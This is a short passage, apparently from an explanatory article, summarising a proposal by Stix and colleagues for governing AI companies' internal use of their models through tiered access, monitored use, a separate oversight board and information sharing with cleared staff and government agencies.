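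Stix and colleagues propose formally separating the two roles. Companies would grant access to internal models in tiers, based on need and possibly on security clearance. A dedicated team would supervise use of the models through technical monitoring and human review, and a separate board would oversee decisions about internal deployment. Companies would also share information about the models' abilities and safeguards with cleared staff and government agencies. More people would then know what a model could do, but the number who could use it might stay the same or fall.
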